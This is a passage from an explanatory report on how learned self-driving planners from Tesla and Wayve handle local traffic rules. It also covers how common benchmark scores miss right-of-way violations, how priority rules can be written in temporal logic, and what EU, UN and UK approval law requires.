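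The most specific explanation is a lack of local training data. Reuters' *Tesla halts driving-assistance software trial in China, pending approval* (2025) reports that Chinese law kept Tesla from training the system on recordings from its two million cars in the country. In the United States, local training makes the system less dependent on accurate navigation maps. Without that training, a car could enter a bus lane at the wrong hour because the map was out of date, because the network misread the sign, or because the network had never learned the rule, even though Tesla knew about it.

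Some of the other reported fines were for going straight from a lane marked for turning. This is illegal in the United States too, so a network trained there should have had plenty of examples. Trouble detecting Chinese road markings or choosing a lane too late seem more likely causes than a missing Chinese rule. Only Tesla could check, by replaying the recordings and looking at what the network had detected.

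In March, Tesla paused a free trial of the system. It said it would release the feature once the software was approved, according to Reuters' *Tesla says will release FSD feature in China after software approval* (2025). China had introduced an approval rule for such updates a few weeks earlier, which explains the pause without the fines. It is unknown whether Tesla changed how the system handles bus lanes.

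### Tesla in Europe

The supervised version of Tesla's system, in which a human driver has to watch the road and remains responsible, was in use in the Netherlands by June 2026. It is a more interesting test of learned traffic rules than Waymo's software because Tesla writes in *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, that the network imitates good human driving and that its handling of traffic rules and signals emerges from this.

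Tesla drove fixed routes in six European cities and recorded more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights, crosswalks and roundabouts. The system passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, failing about 77, or one in 91. It passed 99.2% of the tests at intersections. Tesla classed no event as safety-critical.

These are good results for a system with a driver ready to take over, and they make it very unlikely that the network applies the wrong priority rule at ordinary European roundabouts. They show little about rarer cases. The headline figures don't separate failures to give way from other failures. The intersection figure also includes crossings without priority to the right, so a car could fail at many of the crossings where that rule applies and still pass 99% overall. The cause of the roundabout failures is unknown.

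Tesla's driving system has broken posted speed limits, according to the company's own evidence. Tesla asked for an exemption to let the car exceed the limit it detects so that it can keep up with surrounding traffic. To support the request, the company examined 708 random samples of European driving in which the system exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median of the vehicles around it.

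In those samples, the system had a speed limit to compare its speed with, but it followed the local habit instead of the local law, which is the expected result of imitating human drivers. Tesla regards this as appropriate driving, and it may well be safer than holding up a stream of faster cars. More training on local recordings wouldn't correct it; that would take a hard limit on speed or a change in what the system learns from.

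*Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reported on a later study in which the system exceeded speed limits, overtook bicycles and misidentified road signs. Misreading a sign is a perception error, so the system may break speed limits either because it misreads the limit or because it exceeds a limit it has read correctly.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is more positive. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometers with the system in the Netherlands, or around 600 kilometers per car, without any "relevant incidents". This is one of the few figures here that includes a distance, but it measures the system and the driver together. If a driver brakes to stop the car from pulling out in front of a tram, an authority would not call that an incident. RDW also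 carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own.

Tesla showed Dutch and Swedish regulators other figures that researchers have criticized as misleading, according to Stan (2026) in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*. Tesla acknowledges that its comparisons between the system and human drivers don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may be switching the system on when the driving is easy. EU countries may vote on wider approval on December 15, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026).

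### Wayve's moves between countries

The British company Wayve has published the most detailed claims of successfully moving a learned planner between left-hand and right-hand traffic. Its planner is a single network that drives without a detailed map, so it can't look up a lane's legal direction in a lane graph. Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* and EVMagz reported the results in the table, all of which Wayve measured.

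| Move | Change of driving side | Local training data | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK to US | Left to right | 500 hours, collected over eight weeks | Fivefold after 100 hours, 40-fold after 400 more |
| UK and US to Germany | None that was new to the model | None for the first test | Three times as good as the first US test |
| Japan | None that was new to the model | 1% of the data at first, then 2% | Twofold in a month, later 275% |

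Only the move to the United States tested a new driving side. The model had never seen right-hand traffic, and at first it drove poorly. As in the nuScenes experiments, local recordings helped a lot. After training on 500 hours of American data, the model drove almost as well as it had in Britain. Those 500 hours are about 40% as much driving as nuPlan contains, and the model had already learned the rest of the task from a much larger dataset.

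But these are relative gains on Wayve's internal measure, so they are hard to interpret. A 40-fold improvement could mean going from one safety-driver intervention per mile to one every 40 miles, or from one every 50 miles to one every 2,000.

The German result is weak evidence about the effect of German rules. The model had already learned to keep right from American driving, after training in Britain and the United States, and its performance is compared with its own weak start in another country. Wayve also reported gains after optimization of 275% in Japan and 150% in the United Kingdom, which are 3.75-fold and 2.5-fold improvements. If both came from the same change to the model, the improvement in Japan was only 1.5 times the one in Britain, where the model had already trained, and the rest of Japan's gain was general.

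Wayve also lists right turns on red and four-way stops among the skills its model learned in the United States, with pass rates that rose as the American data grew from 10 to 500 hours. Of the published transfer results, this one comes closest to covering a rule about priority or signals. But the model must also learn to wait where a turn on red is illegal, which is harder than learning to turn and isn't measured by a pass rate for making the turn.

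In 2025, Wayve took one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it, and logged more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving (*Driving the World, Sight Unseen*, 2025). By February 2026 the total had passed 500 cities, according to a company announcement on the site of its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Wayve calls this zero-shot driving, meaning that it didn't fine-tune the model for any particular city. It already had data from all but about 13 (14%) of the first 90 cities, and it may have recorded other cities in the same countries as those 13. Wayve's account doesn't report how often a safety driver intervened or the car broke a rule, so it shows that the model can get around in many places but not how lawfully it drives.

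Wayve and Uber began carrying paying passengers in London on September 3, 2026, with fewer than 20 cars at first, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Each car has a licensed driver at the wheel, and no operator had then completed even the first stage of London's permit process for driverless service, according to Popa's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Wayve's Tokyo fleet collects training data, and the company gave SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, a demonstration drive through the city in 2025, according to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025), but neither is a passenger service.

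## How can compliance with local rules be tested?

A driving score can measure compliance with a local rule only if part of the score depends on that rule. Of four commonly used scores, three have a term for driving direction, red lights or both. None of the four has a term for right of way.

### What the common scores count

The simplest score is the distance between a planner's path and a recorded driver's path. nuPlan's open-loop test, as Karnchanachari and colleagues define it, averages errors in position and heading over several time spans and adds a miss rate. Local law affects this score only through the recorded driver's behavior, so a planner that yields loses points if that driver illegally failed to yield.

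nuPlan's closed-loop score multiplies several penalties by a weighted average. *CaRL* (2025) lists the penalties as at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and failing to make progress. The average combines route completion, time to collision, the speed limit and comfort in a 5:5:4:2 ratio. Under the thresholds in *Driving is a Game* (2025), more than 2 meters in oncoming traffic halves the score and more than 6 meters reduces it to zero.

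NAVSIM v2, a newer benchmark, also tests whether planners obey red lights. Under the definitions in *CodeWAM* (2026), a planner scores zero if its path crosses a red-light region. The penalty for wrong-way driving has the same 2-meter and 6-meter thresholds, but it counts only distance traveled within one second and outside intersections. A car in the oncoming lane therefore loses its whole score only if it moves at 6 meters per second (about 22 km/h) or faster, and it loses nothing at walking pace.

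NAVSIM v2 also cancels a penalty if the human driver in the recording committed the same violation, according to *DriveVLA-M0* (2026). This filter makes the score less sensitive to labeling errors and to justified violations, such as using the opposite lane to pass an obstacle (*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026)). But it can also remove the penalty when a planner has learned the wrong local rule. Suppose the benchmark included the Bronx and Yonkers, and its red-light regions covered the right-turn lanes. In the Bronx, an illegal turn on red would score zero if the recorded driver had waited, but would receive no penalty if the recorded driver had also turned illegally. In Yonkers, a lawful turn on red would score zero unless the recorded driver had also turned.

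The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge rates simulated traffic with the kind of realism score reported for NOMAD and TerraZero. The 2025 version added a term for vehicles that run red lights, with a weight of 0.05 (*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025)). Because the score compares simulated traffic with recordings, simulated cars that always stop at red can lose points where a recorded driver ran the light.

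| Score | Driving direction | Red lights | Right of way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a recorded path | Only through the recorded driver | Only through the recorded driver | Only through the recorded driver |
| nuPlan, closed-loop | Yes | No | No |
| NAVSIM v2 | Yes, outside intersections | Yes | No |
| Waymo realism, 2025 version | No | Yes, compared with recordings | No |

### Full marks for taking someone else's priority

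Two cars approach an unmarked German crossing, both at 10 meters per second, which is below the speed limit. Car A, which the planner drives, is 20 meters from the crossing. Car B comes from the right and is 30 meters away, so A has to let it go first. A keeps its speed instead. B's driver notices and brakes for two seconds, slowing to 4 meters per second. A enters the crossing at 2 seconds and leaves it at 3.25 seconds, when B is still 11 meters away.

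A has broken the law, but nuPlan's closed-loop score doesn't penalize it because A didn't hit anyone, stayed in its lane, obeyed the speed limit and drove smoothly. Its time to collision never fell below about 3 seconds, and nuPlan deducts points only at 0.95 seconds or less.

The illegal maneuver can even score higher. nuPlan measures progress relative to the recorded driver. If that driver also didn't yield, a lawful planner that waits might cover only 80% of the distance, which would lower its score by 0.2 × 5/16, or about 6 points out of 100.

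### Priority to the right as a formula

A program can check for this violation if someone writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* splits this work into two steps: turning the legal sentence into a formula, then defining every term precisely enough to compute it.

For cars A and B, the rule could be:

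G [ unmarked ∧ right(B, A) ∧ near(B) ∧ ¬in(A) → ( ¬in(A) U clear(B) ) ]

G means "at every moment" and U means "until". The symbols ∧, ¬ and → stand for "and", "not" and "if … then". The terms in the formula, called predicates, mean the following:

- unmarked: no sign, light or marking sets the priority at this crossing.
- right(B, A): B approaches from the road on A's right.
- near(B): B is closer to the crossing than its stopping distance, which is 1.5v + v²/6 meters at speed v.
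- in(A): some part of A is inside the crossing.
- clear(B): B has left the crossing, or the two drivers have agreed that A may go first.

In words, if B is on the right and near while A is still outside, A has to stay outside until B is clear.

The stopping distance is based on a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 3 meters per second squared. Both values come from *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The regulation uses them to set the gap an automated car must leave when it crosses traffic with priority, unless a more specific traffic rule applies.

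| Time | A | B | B's stopping distance | near(B) | in(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m before the crossing | 30 m away at 10 m/s | 31.7 m | True | False |
| 1 s | 10 m before the crossing | 21.5 m away at 7 m/s | 18.7 m | False | False |
| 2 s | Enters | 16 m away at 4 m/s | 8.7 m | False | True |
| 3.25 s | Leaves | 11 m away at 4 m/s | 8.7 m | False | False |

At 0 seconds all four conditions hold, so A must stay out of the crossing until B has cleared it. A enters at 2 seconds, when B has neither cleared the crossing nor agreed to let A enter, so the check reports a violation.

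The "until" is essential here. A simpler check that tested only whether B is near when A enters would detect no violation, because B has braked and is no longer near by then. A planner could pass that check by driving so assertively that other drivers always slow down early.

### The same two cars in another country

To change the jurisdiction, an engineer replaces right(B, A), the clause that determines who has priority. The rest of the formula can stay.

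| Place | Clause that replaces right(B, A) | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | right(B, A) | Violation |
| Netherlands | right(B, A) ∨ tram(B) | Violation |
| Most US states | right(B, A) ∧ together(A, B) | Depends on the definition of "together" |
| Britain | None, so the rule imposes no duty | No violation of this rule |

The symbol ∨ means "or". Under the Dutch clause, A must wait for a tram from either side, but B is a car, so the result is the same as in Germany.

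In the American clause, together(A, B) means that the two cars arrive at about the same time. At their initial speeds, A would arrive after 2 seconds and B after 3. If "about the same time" means within half a second, A arrives first and may go. If it means within a second and a half, A has to wait. The legal result for the same two paths therefore depends on a threshold that the engineer has to choose.

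In Britain, A does not violate anyone's priority, but forcing another driver to brake may breach the Highway Code's advice to take great care. A program would need a separate definition of "great care" to check for such a breach.

### From traffic codes to logic

Researchers have formalized parts of several countries' traffic codes. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) covers the 14 junction rules of the British Highway Code, including the duty to give way to main-road traffic at broken white lines. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) has formulas for yielding at roundabouts and junctions. They use a predicate, much like right(B, A), for whether one entrance is to the right of another. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* describes other work that formalizes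 rules on following distance and overtaking from German law and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

Most of the published violation rates discussed earlier concern following distance and merging, and none covers priority to the right. That rule is harder to check because the program needs both cars' paths, the junction's layout and every sign that might override the rule.

A formula can also measure how narrowly a car passed or failed, which the survey calls robustness. In the German example, B was 1.7 meters inside the limit for "near", so A's maneuver would have passed if B had started 2 meters farther back. A tester who sees the margin can treat this case differently from one in which B was 10 meters away.

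Writing formulas by hand is slow, so several groups use language models to translate traffic codes. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo turn rules from the German code and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic, a temporal logic that can express time limits. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) presents a four-stage translation into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives driving requirements for particular scenarios from traffic laws. Language models can also help write the tests. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), they draft formulas that describe dangerous situations, and a generator turns the formulas into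 scenarios.

A translated formula can be grammatically correct and still mean the wrong thing. A language model might, for example, omit the "until" from the priority-to-the-right rule. Engineers can catch such mistakes by running each formula on short examples with known answers, such as the situation with two cars above. There, the German formula must report a violation and the British one must not.

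### Vague terms, exceptions and human violations

Traffic codes often use terms such as "abruptly", "in good time" and "great care", and a program needs a number for each. The number matters most in borderline cases, where courts might also disagree. A tester can run the check with a strict and a lenient value, and if the planner fails under both, the exact value doesn't matter.

Exceptions usually go into the "if" part of a formula. The German formula, for example, needs a condition that excludes cars coming off a farm track or over a lowered curb. Other exceptions are hard to compute. The predicate clear(B) depends on whether two people have reached an understanding, perhaps through a nod that no sensor recorded. Without a record of the nod, a checker would report a violation even though A's driver had permission to go.

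Having priority also doesn't entitle a driver to cause a crash. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua summarize this principle as "right of way is given, not taken". In their example, a car is stuck in an intersection after its light has turned red, and a driver with a green light and enough distance to brake still has to stop for it. A planner therefore needs a second check that penalizes it for insisting on its priority when the other driver clearly isn't waiting.

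Finally, human drivers break these rules themselves, so recordings of their driving are a poor standard for compliance. If a formula classifies 10% of recorded drivers as failing to yield, its definition of yielding may be too strict, or the drivers may really have broken the law. Someone has to examine a sample of the cases to find out. Even with an accurate human violation rate, a regulator would still have to decide what rate to accept from a machine.

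### Changing only the jurisdiction

A planner can pass every check in one city without learning that some traffic rules are local. A paired test can reveal this gap. The tester keeps the scene fixed, changes only the jurisdiction, and checks whether the planner's action changes when the law does and stays the same otherwise. GeoDrive-Bench selected questions with a rule swap, which uses part of this idea.

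Suppose a tester shows four planners the same 100 clear junctions, each with a plain red light and no sign. Each junction appears three times, labeled as Yonkers, the Bronx and Albany. The law permits a right turn on red at these junctions in Yonkers and Albany but forbids it in the Bronx.

| Planner (invented figures) | Turns in "Yonkers" | Turns in "the Bronx" | Turns in "Albany" |
|---|---|---|---|
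| Ignores the label | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Never turns on red | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes with any label | 60 | 2 | 25 |
| Follows the local rule | 60 | 2 | 59 |

Without Albany, the last two planners would look identical. The third has learned to vary its behavior by city, perhaps from how busy each city's streets are, but it hasn't learned the legal difference.

Waiting is legal in all three places, so this test can't show whether the planner that never turns has learned the Bronx's ban. Rules that require different actions in different places, such as which side of the road to drive on, are more informative.

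Testing for rare violations takes many scenes. If a planner makes no illegal turns in 300 independent scenes, the tester can be 95% confident only that it makes them in fewer than about 1% of scenes. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 scenes with no illegal turns.

How a tester changes the jurisdiction depends on the planner. For AnyD, the tester changes the city label. For a system like LLaDA, the tester changes the handbook and the place name. A planner that infers its location from camera images is harder to test because the tester has to edit license plates and road markings. These edits also change the scene slightly, so the tester needs edits of similar size that leave the jurisdiction unchanged as controls.

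### What approval law requires

The EU's 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles requires the driving system to comply with the "traffic rules of the country of operation". The manufacturer must declare the countries or areas where the system will operate and analyze how its decisions comply with national rules. The approval authority then checks the car in real traffic, including whether it follows those rules. The regulation's main text sets numerical gaps for crossing priority traffic, but national law determines who has priority.

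The EU added an explicit right-of-way test in March 2026, but only for cars that park themselves. In the test set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), another vehicle reaches a junction at about the same time as the automated car and drives through, and the automated car must follow the right-of-way rules. The authority sets the pass mark. A car that stops for everybody could pass, because the basic test includes no case in which the automated car has priority. This weakness is tolerable in a parking area at no more than 30 km/h, but the test would be inadequate for city streets.

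Worldwide rules for automated driving are close to taking effect. A UN forum adopted two texts on June 24, 2026, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). One is UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognize one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, takes effect only through each country's own legislation. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a notice dated July 30 (United Nations, 2026), member countries have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

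Manufacturers will have to show in simulation, on test tracks and on the road that their systems comply with traffic rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also describe the system's geographic limits, but the draft global text sets no quantitative performance requirements, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out. Both texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management and documented safety argument than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*.

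Mutual recognition makes local rules harder to supervise. If Germany approves a car that will also drive in Japan, German officials have to judge evidence about Japanese law. At a January 2026 session, Switzerland asked whether the draft's provisions on the competencies of approval authorities also covered countries that receive an approval. The British representative said they applied only to the authority that grants the approval.

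Regulators are still working on requirements and ways to assess them. In September 2026 the UK reported that some requirements in Regulation No. 185 lack specific provisions for assessment, according to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need separate requirements, because it is hard to reconstruct why they made a decision. In the United States, NHTSA is considering a chapter on "Adherence to Multi-Jurisdictional Laws" for its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until at least July 2027.

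Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the safety standard for automated vehicles at that of careful and competent human drivers. The government published draft principles for applying this standard on June 17, 2026 (UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026)). Obeying traffic rules is one of the draft's five themes, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), and the final version is due to go before Parliament in 2027. A developer who relies on this standard would still have to turn it into specific tests of British rules.

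### Publishing the rules as data

A checker also needs data on which rule applies at each junction. Some governments have begun to make this information available to machines. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets ministers require local authorities to supply digital details of their traffic regulation orders, the legal documents behind many speed limits, bus lanes and banned turns. In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2022/670 covers the sharing of road data, including speed limits and access restrictions, in machine-readable formats.

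This kind of data works best for restrictions at particular places. Priority to the right applies across a whole country without an order for each crossing, so an engineer still has to encode it separately. The local default also determines what a missing entry means. If a database lists no special rule for a red light, a car may turn right in Yonkers but has to wait in the Bronx.
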